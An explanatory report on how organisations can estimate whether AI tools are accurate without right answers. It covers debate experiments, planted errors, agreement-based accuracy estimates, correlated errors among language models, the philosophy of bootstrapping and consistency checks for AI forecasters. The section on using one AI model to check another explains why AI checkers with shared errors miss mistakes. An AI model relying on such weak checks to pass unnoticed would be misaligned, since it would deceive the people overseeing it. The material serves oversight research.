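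Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested judges on ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the subject. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When judges had a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

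The 16-point rise is less impressive than it looks because the judges started below the 50% that guessing would give. Judges who lost faith in their first answer and guessed at random would have gained almost 9 of those points. The percentages imply that the debate group had about 90 judges, too few to show reliably that its final score of 57.6% was better than guessing. Combining the judges' votes raised accuracy to 62.5%, or 65.3% when more confident judges counted for more. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other didn't improve accuracy.

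An earlier experiment found an effect in the same direction, from a higher starting accuracy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy in judging factual claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%. The gain was about the same for people who accepted the scientific consensus and people who doubted it. A single adviser lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% among those who accepted the consensus.

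Jain and colleagues also tried a one-round debate, in which the fact-checker's output presented one argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. The debate neither helped nor misled people, who may have ignored it. Carro and colleagues cite a finding that debate helps only when the debaters can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can. That could explain Jain's result, because the AI was worse than people at judging the 280 sentences. Carro and colleagues also review earlier studies in which debate worked more reliably when the debaters could see a source that the judge couldn't.

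Replacing the human judge with a cheaper AI model gives mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could have been due to chance. For the flood wall, a debate could alert the planners that the harbour is sinking, but it couldn't settle whether the ice sheet will hold, because neither debater knows.

### Seeded cases and the effect of rarity

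An organisation can plant errors to test whether its staff catch them. Airports do this in X-ray screening, where software adds the image of a gun or knife to the scan of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds or fails to respond, a message reveals that the weapon was artificial. The supervisor knows how many weapons the software inserted, so they can calculate the share that each screener found.

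If a screener finds 40 of 50 inserted weapons, the estimated detection rate is 80%, and the true rate probably lies between 67% and 89%. A random audit would take far longer. If one bag in 100,000 held a real weapon (an invented figure), an airport would have to search about five million bags by hand to find 50. A hospital could similarly plant wrong AI reports to learn whether its doctors catch them, provided it withdraws each one before anyone treats a patient based on it.

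The detection rate can also help estimate how many real errors doctors miss. Suppose they report 40 real AI errors in a year. If they catch 80% of planted errors, the estimate is that there were 50 real errors and they missed 10. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If the doctors catch only half of the real errors, there were 80 and they missed 40.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Someone who almost never finds anything stops searching sooner and wants stronger evidence before raising an alarm. To see why, treat a screener's suspicion of each bag as a number. For harmless bags it averages 0 and for bags with a weapon it averages 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The screener opens every bag that scores above some cutoff. If a share *p* of bags contain a weapon, the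 cutoff that gives the fewest mistakes overall is

1 + ½ ln[(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*].

When half the bags contain a weapon, the cutoff is 1 and the screener misses 16% of weapons. When 2% do, the cutoff rises to about 2.95 and the same screener, with the same eyesight, misses 83%. Real screeners shouldn't raise the cutoff nearly that much, because missing a weapon is much worse than opening a harmless bag. If it is 49 times as bad, the best cutoff at 2% is 1 again. But years of harmless bags push people toward a higher cutoff.

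Seeding partly counteracts this, because the screener finds something now and then. The programme therefore measures how alert people are while it is running, and the 80% would probably fall if the airport switched it off. Experiments on AI advice have a similar weakness. The trials with physicians planted errors in half of the recommendations, and Dratsch and colleagues planted them in 30% of the later ones, while the lung-tissue tool was wrong about once in 44 readings. A doctor who has already seen one absurd recommendation has good reason to check the next one carefully, so these trials may understate how often people miss an error that comes after weeks of good advice.

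Planted errors may differ from real ones in other ways. Screeners can come to recognise the weapon images the software uses. People who plant errors in AI reports can only plant ones they think of, and they tend to choose ones that an expert can definitely call wrong. The tool's own errors may be subtler, and some may be mistakes that the expert would make too. Organisations can make planted errors more realistic by reusing confirmed errors from the tool's past work, but these include only the errors that somebody found. No organisation can plant the ice-sheet error in the flood forecast, because nobody has the right answer.

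Planted errors can also make users underestimate the tool. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that made one, three or five errors in ten attempts at drawing diagrams, then let them bid for the chance to use it to earn 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Staff who mistake many planted errors for real ones will likewise use a good tool too little, which is one reason to tell them about each planted error soon after they respond, as airports do.

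### Whether checking makes people better checkers

People who use a tool that is nearly always right have little reason to practise finding errors. Trattner (2026) models this problem formally in *Verification Learning Theory*. In the model, a person judges whether evidence supports a claim, and an AI assistant offers a verdict. For example, the claim might be that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, when the only trial was in trained athletes. The person can copy the assistant's verdict that the evidence is insufficient, or can check who took part in the trial. Trattner proposes that people learn to judge such claims mainly by checking them, and that they learn the same amount from a check whatever prompted it.

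How often people check depends on how reliable they think the assistant is. In the model,

perceived reliability = (*κρ* + *m*) ÷ (*κ* + *n*),

where *ρ* is the reliability they have been told to expect, *κ* is how many verdicts that statement is worth to them, and *m* is how many of the *n* verdicts they have seen proved right. Suppose someone hears that the assistant is right 90% of the time, gives the statement the weight of 10 verdicts, and then sees 20 correct ones. Perceived reliability is now (9 + 20) ÷ 30, or 97%, so the warning has largely worn off.

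In Trattner's simulations, people checked 16% of claims when they believed the assistant was always right, 40% when they had heard that it makes errors but never saw any, and 57% when it actually made errors. When asked questions that can't be answered by copying, such as which change to the trial would alter the verdict, the simulated people checked every time, and 90 days later they judged new claims better without the assistant, by a median of about 6 percentage points.

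These figures follow from the model's assumptions and the values Trattner chose, and no person took part. To support some parts of the model, Trattner cites experiments in which people who had seen an automated aid fail checked it more, and in which school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam without it. No one has yet tested the model's distinctive claims that a warning about errors is enough to improve unaided judgement months later, and that the warning stops making a difference once the task forces people to check. Trattner estimates that testing the second claim to within 2 percentage points would need about 530 people in each group.

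The model also assumes that after every claim, people receive a correct explanation from a source other than the assistant. Trattner explicitly excludes practice without such feedback, which is the flood-wall planners' situation. Seeded cases could supply this feedback, because whoever planted the error can explain it afterwards. The planners could also borrow the kind of question that can't be answered by copying the assistant, and each say which single change in the evidence would make the low wall the better choice. A forecast that says only "build high" doesn't contain that answer. Nobody has tested whether this exercise would help anyone spot the next wrong forecast.

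## Can a tool's error rate be estimated without any right answers?

An organisation that has no right answers can't plant errors, but it can give the same questions to several judges, human or machine, and count how often they agree. Agreement rates among three judges are enough to estimate how accurate each one is, as long as they make their mistakes independently, but the agreement rate between only two is not.

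### Getting accuracy from agreement

Suppose three judges answer a long list of yes-or-no questions, and that *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ are their chances of being right. For each pair, double the agreement rate and subtract 1, and call the result *c*. Two people tossing coins would get a *c* of 0, and two who always agree would get 1. If errors are independent, the agreement formula for a person and a tool turns into a simple product:

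*c*₁₂ = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1).

Multiplying *c*₁₂ by *c*₁₃ and dividing by *c*₂₃ cancels everything to do with judges 2 and 3, which leaves

2*a*₁ − 1 = √(*c*₁₂*c*₁₃ ÷ *c*₂₃).

If three judges are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, the first two agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The values of *c* are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Since 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 is 0.64, whose square root is 0.8, *a*₁ is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the other two judges, so someone who knew only the three agreement rates could recover all three accuracies.

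With 1,000 questions and no right answers, the estimate of the best judge's accuracy would usually fall within about 5 percentage points of the true value, 90%. About 145 questions would give the same precision if the right answers were known.

The formula depends on three assumptions:

- **Independent errors.** This has to be true of every pair of judges.
- **Accuracy above chance.** Judges who were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would produce the same three agreement rates, because two people who are nearly always wrong about yes-or-no questions nearly always agree.
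- **Equal accuracy on both kinds of case.** Each judge must be as good at recognising a "yes" as a "no". Suppose 10% of patients have a disease and three doctors declare every patient healthy. They always agree, so the formula gives each of them 100%, although they have missed every sick patient.

### Doctors, tests and an algorithm

Statisticians found ways to drop the third assumption more than forty years ago. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating the error rates of several observers, such as anaesthetists assessing the same patients, when nobody knows the true answers. It gives each observer a separate error rate for each kind of case, and can handle more than two possible answers. For yes-or-no questions, a computer runs it as follows:

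1. For each case, take the share of observers who said "yes" as a first guess at the probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Treating those guesses as if they were right, estimate how often each observer says "yes" when the answer is "yes" and "no" when it is "no", and how common "yes" cases are.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability for every case, giving more weight to observers who now seem more accurate.
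4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The weighting can make a large difference. If the 90% judge says "yes" and the 80% and 70% judges say "no", a majority vote gives "no". But the first judge's answer favours "yes" by 9 to 1, and the other two together favour "no" by about 9.3 to 1, so the case is almost a toss-up.

In 1980 Siu Hui and Stephen Walter solved a related problem in medicine, where doctors may have only two tests for a disease and no perfect test to compare them with. They used both tests in two populations with different rates of the disease. Each population supplies three independent figures (the shares of people testing positive on both tests, on the first only and on the second only), which gives six figures for estimating six unknowns: how often each test detects the disease, how often each correctly clears a healthy person, and how common the disease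 is in each population. The method requires each test to work equally well in both populations. It also requires the two tests' errors to be independent of each other, both among people with the disease and among people without it. Two skin tests that both react to a related but harmless bacterium would fail this second requirement.

### Two copies of the same tool

Suppose an organisation has one person who is right 80% of the time and a tool that is right 70% of the time. It needs a third judge, so it runs a second copy of the tool. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the person on 62% of questions. The formula therefore gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for the copies and 62% for the person.

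No one could detect the mistake from the agreement rates, because two perfect tools and a person who was right 62% of the time would have produced the same rates. A plausible answer from the formula therefore doesn't show that the assumptions hold. Occasionally the formula gives an impossible answer, such as an accuracy above 100%, which is a sign that an assumption has failed or that there are too few cases.

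Two tools can cause the same problem even if their errors overlap much less than those of two copies. Suppose the second tool is a different product, also right 70% of the time, whose errors are correlated with the first tool's. (A correlation of 0 means that the errors are independent, and 1 means that they always occur together.) At a correlation of only about 0.1, the person appears no more accurate than the tools. At 0.39, each tool appears to be right 85% of the time and the person 67%, so the organisation would wrongly trust the tools over the person.

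### How often AI models make the same mistakes

The average correlation of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. A majority vote among nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

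A standard formula converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, it is

*k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

For Kohli's panel, this comes to about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the number above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Dawid and Skene's algorithm did worse than a simple majority vote on these items (70.7%), presumably because it treated the models' shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy. It did slightly better than the vote on another of Kohli's datasets.

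*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found shared errors across many more models than these nine. It analysed answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and one with 71. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company or with the same underlying design. They also overlapped more between more accurate models, even when those models came from different companies and had different designs.

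Newer models also tend to err on the same cases. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

Some of this overlap could arise because certain questions are hard for everyone. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that all 32 of its AI judges were wrong together on 38, 8 and 4 items in three datasets, when far fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. It notes that difficulty alone could produce such clusters. Kohli allowed for difficulty by grouping items by how much people disagreed about them, which explained 7–14% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset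 and no more than about a third on any dataset. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by how weaker models did, and adjusting for it left the correlation among the strongest models almost unchanged on the same 400 pairs. But the questions that are hard for people or weak models may not be the ones that are hard for strong models.

Mistakes in the answer key could also make models' errors look correlated. When the key is wrong, every model that gets the right answer counts as wrong, so accurate models appear to fail together. Hossain and colleagues corrupted up to 10% of their key and found little change in the correlation among ten weaker models. Those models make so many real errors that a few false ones hardly change the correlation. But for two models that are each wrong only 5% of the time, independently of each other, a key with 3% wrong answers would produce an apparent correlation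 of about 0.33. The 0.56 may therefore overstate how correlated the best models' errors are.

A similar doubt applies to tasks where the "right" answer is a human rating. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with AI judges built specifically for making decisions, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one of those judges. The systems may all have shared a flaw, or the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions.

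### Using one AI to check another

Shared errors matter most to an organisation that uses a second model to check the first. Suppose the first model is wrong in 80 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and a person reviews every case where the second model disagrees. The table compares three checkers: an imaginary one whose errors are independent of the first model's, one as strong as the first model, and a much weaker one that anyone can download and run. The last two rows use the average accuracies and correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured.

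| Second model | Errors it exposes, out of 80 | Correct answers it disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 92% accurate, independent errors | 74 | 74 |
| 92% accurate, correlation 0.56 | 32 | 32 |
| 66% accurate, correlation 0.07 | 44 | 304 |

The strong checker repeats about 60% of the first model's mistakes. The weak checker exposes more of them because it fails on different questions, but the person then has to review nearly 350 cases instead of 64. The extra work might be worthwhile for surgical decisions, but probably not for sorting customer complaints.

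Choosing a checker from a different company may not help much. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, strong models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Google models. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones doubled the number of equivalent independent votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of just GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%, so more independent evidence doesn't guarantee a more accurate vote.

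If the organisation uses the second model's answers as an answer key, the errors will also distort its comparison of tools. Kim and colleagues found that an AI judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it makes the same mistake. It underrates more accurate models, because it marks their correct answers as wrong when its own answer is wrong.

The rate at which two models disagree gives a minimum for their combined error rate. If they give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. So if they disagree on 20% of cases, their error rates add up to at least 20%, and at least one model is wrong on 10% of cases or more. This holds however their errors are correlated. An organisation can therefore learn from disagreement alone that its tools are worse than it thought, but it can't conclude that they are good just because they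 agree.

Hossain and colleagues recommend checking a small set of cases by hand to learn how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. This is a sensible use of the random audits described earlier, but it requires checking many cases when errors are rare. If a model is right 92% of the time, a hundred checked cases would contain only about eight of its errors, too few to measure how much they overlap with another model's.

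### When experts agree and nobody sees the outcome

Organisations that observe outcomes for only some cases can sometimes also use their experts' consistent decisions as evidence. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose using these decisions to fill in missing outcomes. Their example is the Allegheny child-welfare hotline, where outcomes are missing for families whom call workers screen out.

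The researchers first train a model to predict the workers' decisions from the information on file. If the predicted chance of an investigation is below 5%, they assume the workers were right to see no serious risk, and add the case to the training data as one where the child would not have been removed from home. For other cases they use the recorded outcomes. This made no difference to overall performance on the county's records from 2010 to 2014, probably because there were few calls that workers were almost certain to screen out. It improved performance considerably on partly simulated data, where the researchers had made the workers' confident decisions correct.

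A later version of the method is designed for calls assessed by only one worker, as most are. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, check whether a prediction of the workers' decision rests on past decisions by many workers or only a few. If the prediction is confident and rests on decisions by many workers, they treat it as the experts' shared view and train the tool on it instead of the recorded outcome. This can help even when an outcome exists, because the outcome may measure the wrong thing. For example, a child can be at risk and benefit from help without ever being removed from home. In Allegheny, they found cases that workers consistently treated as high-risk but a model trained on removals did not, and their method identified such cases more precisely.

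Both papers assume that experts who agree are usually right. Suppose every loan officer at a bank wrongly believes that people from one district don't repay, and they reject 98% of applicants from there. Using the 2018 method, the bank would record the rejected applicants as defaulters. If 90% of them would have repaid, 90% of the added records would be false, and a tool trained on those records would learn the officers' prejudice.

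The bank would have little chance of noticing, because it has outcomes mainly where its officers disagree. Comparing lenient officers with strict ones wouldn't help, because even the lenient ones reject nearly everyone from the district. The consistency method therefore substitutes expert opinion for the missing outcomes in cases where nobody can check that opinion. The 2021 paper acknowledges that data alone can't establish whether consistent experts are right, and suggests comparing decisions across demographic groups for signs of bias. That comparison can't settle the matter either, because a difference between groups could reflect a real difference in risk.

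Experts may also agree for reasons unrelated to prediction. The 2018 paper gives the example of defendants who are legally ineligible for bail. Every judge would detain them because the law requires it, so the judges' agreement is not evidence that any of these defendants would have missed a court date. Before using consistency in place of outcomes, an organisation needs to know why its experts agree, and whether they reached their views separately or learned them from the same training manual.

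### Can a source prove its own reliability?

Simply asking an AI tool how accurate it is would not settle the question, because its answer may be as unreliable as its other outputs. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought that using reason to prove that reason is reliable was as ridiculous as asking a man whether he was honest, a question to which an honest man and a liar would both say yes.

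Alston (1986) gave the problem its modern name in *Epistemic Circularity*. An argument is epistemically circular if it defends the reliability of a source with evidence from the same source. Suppose you look out of the window and believe there is a goldfinch outside, and I check by looking too. If I do this many times and find that you are nearly always right, I have evidence that eyesight is reliable, but I relied on eyesight to gather it. Checking against photographs would also rely on eyesight.

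The track-record argument for eyesight differs from ordinary circular reasoning because "eyesight is reliable" isn't one of its premises. Alston argues that the track record can still give me good reason to trust my eyesight, if I can reasonably believe what I see without first proving that my eyesight is reliable. But the argument can't persuade anyone who doubts eyesight, because that person would doubt every entry in the record.

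Two later philosophers, Jonathan Vogel and Stewart Cohen, raised a problem for this position. In Vogel's example, from 2000, a driver called Roxanne has a reliable fuel gauge but no evidence that it is reliable. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right. She reasons the same way the next day, when it reads "¼". After ten days she has recorded a perfect track record for the gauge and decides that it is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and most agree that she has learned nothing about the gauge.

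The example is a problem for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. The gauge, Roxanne's eyes and her reasoning are all reliable, so by this theory her conclusion is justified. Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory that lets a source provide knowledge before the person knows that it is reliable. *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* quotes the principle that such theories reject, which is that a source K can yield knowledge for a person S "only if S knows K is reliable".

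A strict version of this principle, which requires knowing that a source is reliable before relying on it, would stop Roxanne but also threaten everyone else. To know that one source is reliable, a person would have to rely on a second, which would need checking against a third, until they ran out of sources or returned to one they had already used. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* traces this difficulty to the ancient sceptics and concludes that nobody has fully solved it. Philosophers are still working on it, as in *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025).

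### Replies to the bootstrapping problem

Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, argues that Roxanne goes wrong on the first day. If she has no reason to think the gauge is reliable, she isn't justified in believing that the tank is full, or in believing anything she infers from that. On this view, a source's testimony about its own reliability is no different from its other testimony. Someone with no reason to trust an AI tool has no reason to believe either its forecast or its claim to be accurate. It is then hard to explain how anyone could acquire a first reason to trust anything.

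James Van Cleve accepts some bootstrapping because he thinks the alternative is to admit that we know nothing. In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp (2013) argue that modest restrictions on bootstrapping would rule out cases like Roxanne's without banning it entirely. Others hold that a circular argument's only flaw is that it can't convince a doubter. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this doesn't explain what is wrong in Roxanne's case, because nobody doubts the gauge and the problem is that she has no information about its reliability.

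Titelbaum's diagnosis in *Tell Me You Love Me* is more useful to someone testing an AI tool. Roxanne is running what he calls a no-lose investigation. She knows in advance that if the gauge is reliable, she will end up with support for that conclusion, and that if it isn't, she will find no evidence against it. In his example, a king wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he is one, and to invent convincing stories if he isn't. The king will hear the same kind of stories either way, so he can't learn the answer from them, even if they are all true. Titelbaum argues that no correct theory of justification would allow such an investigation to succeed, except in a few odd cases, such as some involving memory loss.

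The two copies of the tool had the same fault, so they would have agreed on every question and scored 100% whether the tool was right 70% of the time or 95%. Three separately developed judges, by contrast, could have low agreement rates. But their agreement wouldn't show that they are independent, so the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as how their developers built them or a sample of checked cases.

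### What an independent check adds

Roxanne could check the gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank. Suppose she believes that the dipstick is always right and that the gauge is equally likely to be perfect or to show one of five levels at random. A perfect gauge would match the dipstick every time, while a random one would match it one time in five. Each match therefore multiplies the odds that the gauge is perfect by 5, so three matches raise them from even to 125 to 1. Comparing the gauge with itself leaves the odds unchanged, however often she does it, because a random gauge would also match itself every time.

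An imperfect check can be useful, but only if it is less likely to support the tool when the tool is wrong than when it is right. Titelbaum notes that philosophers often recommend independent checks without explaining what "independent" means. Measurements of correlated errors suggest treating independence as a matter of degree. If two models are each right 92% of the time and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right more than 99% of the time. At the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured, it is right about 95% of the time. The second model still helps, but a user who assumed its errors were independent would expect fewer than 1 in 100 agreed answers to be wrong, when about 5 in 100 would be.

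For the flood wall, three AI models asked whether the ice sheet will hold could all give confident answers based on the same few scientific papers. Traces of ancient shorelines would be a better check because they show how far the sea rose in past warm periods, regardless of the models' assumptions, although the past may be an imperfect guide to 2060. The planners can also check a single model without outside evidence, as long as they use a test it could fail. If the fuel gauge in a parked car reads "full" and then "half" a minute later, Roxanne can tell without a dipstick that at least one reading is wrong.

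## How can a long-range forecast be tested before its date arrives?

A contradiction like the one in Roxanne's parked car can expose a bad forecast decades before its date, but most people would first ask about the forecaster's record. AI systems now have a good record on questions that resolve within weeks or months, but they haven't existed long enough to have one on questions that take decades.

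### How well AI systems forecast the near future

Researchers usually compare AI systems with superforecasters, people who have repeatedly ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute makes this comparison in an ongoing test called ForecastBench. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and software generates the rest from sources such as economic statistics. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On the market questions, a system from the startup Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI had done before. In September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a four-month contest with hundreds of entrants, and two others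 came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Superforecasters last submitted predictions to ForecastBench in 2024, so people and machines answered different questions and the July comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair, and the Institute itself warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The Metaculus result avoids this problem because everyone answered the same questions at the same time, though the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best.

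One of several reasons to doubt that this skill extends to 2060 is the length of the horizon. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons.

Short-range forecasters can also often look up a market price, but no such price exists for the flood wall. *The copier line*, an August 2026 analysis of ForecastBench's market questions, found no forecaster that reliably beat the price it had been given. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Guo (2026) had four leading models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market.

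The planners also need to know what would happen if they built the low wall, which is a conditional question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The Institute's experts thought that the systems had since improved but still trailed the best human forecasters. Conditional forecasts are hard to test because only one of the alternatives happens. The Institute is therefore trying them out on Freeciv, a strategy game in which a researcher can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows.

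Finally, good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little. This works badly for unprecedented events. In the summer of 2026, Alexander notes, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one within months. A single miss like this could be chance, but forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. The collapse of a large ice sheet would also be unprecedented in the modern record.

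### What people have managed over 25 years

The best evidence on long-range accuracy comes from human forecasters. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

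Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat both the generalists and a formula that gave every country the average rate of change, even though the researchers had calculated that rate with hindsight. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), the researchers' reply to commentators, measures the forecasters' performance with the AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Specialists scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while generalists scored 0.93 and 0.89. India, Pakistan and North Korea all went on to declare themselves nuclear powers. On average, specialists had put the 25-year chance of this at 71–75% for the three countries, and generalists had put it at 51–54%.

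Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes, and the AUC fell from about 0.86 to 0.75. Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, suggested that expertise helps when the causes of an event are regular but not obvious. A country needs particular technology and motives to build a nuclear bomb, whereas borders change for many local reasons. Sea level is probably closer to the nuclear case because physical laws drive it, but that helps only if the forecaster has the right physics for the ice.

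The study is weaker evidence than the AUC figures suggest. The researchers deliberately chose slow-moving questions that forecasters had a chance of getting right, and 65% of the answers were zero. The proliferation result depends entirely on three countries. The specialists kept their lead when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also acquired nuclear weapons, but nobody can rerun history to find out how typical the real outcome was.

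The 1997 group also forecast the use of nuclear weapons in war:

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such war had happened by 2022, so the specialists have the better record. It makes little difference which group one trusts about 2097, because their forecasts for that year are almost the same. A nuclear war before 2007 would also have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists an average Brier score of 0.85, against 0.73 for the others (lower scores are better).

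Tetlock and colleagues also checked whether each person's forecasts were consistent with each other. If the risk of an event is steady and someone puts it at 10% over five years, they should put it at 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, over 25 years. Someone who expects the risk to fall could reasonably give a lower figure. Most people who gave a five-year risk of 10% or more raised it too slowly over the longer periods to match the formula. The proliferation specialists came closest to it, and they were also the most accurate. A researcher could have checked the forecasts' consistency in 1997, without waiting for any outcomes.

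### Checking forecasts for contradictions

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing AI models by checking whether their answers to logically related questions can all be right together. The researcher has to ask the questions separately, because a model that sees them side by side can adjust its answers to agree. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed ten such checks.

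- Negation: the chances that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%. If the flood model gives 20% for a rise of more than half a metre, and later gives 70% for a rise of no more than that, the total is only 90%.
- Conditional probability: suppose the model gives a 30% chance that an ice sheet will weaken, and a 60% chance of the large rise if it does. The chance of both must be 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%. If the model says 12%, at least one of the three numbers is wrong.
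- Expected evidence: a forecast must equal the average of what it would become after learning some further fact, weighted by the chance of each answer. Suppose the model also gives a 10% chance of the large rise if the ice sheet doesn't weaken. The overall chance should then be (0.3 × 60%) + (0.7 × 10%), or 25%, and the model said 20%.

Paleka and colleagues compare failures on different checks by converting them into money. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, and has to trade at those prices. Someone who sells it a $1 bet on each collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens, a guaranteed 10-cent profit called arbitrage.

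A model that traded without limit at fixed prices would lose without limit, so the measure uses a market that changes its price as people trade. In this market, a trader who moves the price of an event from *a* to *b* earns ln(*b* ÷ *a*) if the event happens and ln[(1 − *b*) ÷ (1 − *a*)] if it doesn't. The trader's best plan is to move 0.5 down to about 0.4495 and 0.6 down to about 0.5505, which now add up to 1. The profit is

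- if the event happens: ln(0.4495 ÷ 0.5) + ln(0.4495 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.01
- if it doesn't: ln(0.5505 ÷ 0.5) + ln(0.5505 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 0.01

For any pair of forecasts *p* and *q* for an event and its negation, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln[√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)].

Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, so that ordinary variation between runs doesn't matter. Probabilities of 0.5 for an event and 0.51 for its opposite add up to 1.01 instead of 1, which scores only about 0.0001. An error of the same size scores higher near 0 or 1, because the difference between 1% and 11% matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%. For example, probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, which scores about 0.057.

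### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Early language models often contradicted themselves. Under the negation rule, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen must sum to 100%. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers broke this rule by more than 20 percentage points on 11% of questions, compared with 53% for the older GPT-3.5. In a separate test on bail decisions, they could identify errors without knowing what the defendants did later: in 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5 refused bail but would have granted it if the defendant's criminal record had been worse.

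Paleka and colleagues then asked whether contradictions predict inaccuracy. They tested forecasters based on eight models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions that had since resolved. The table shows how closely the forecasters' arbitrage scores tracked their Brier scores. A positive figure means more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions from news articles |
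|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

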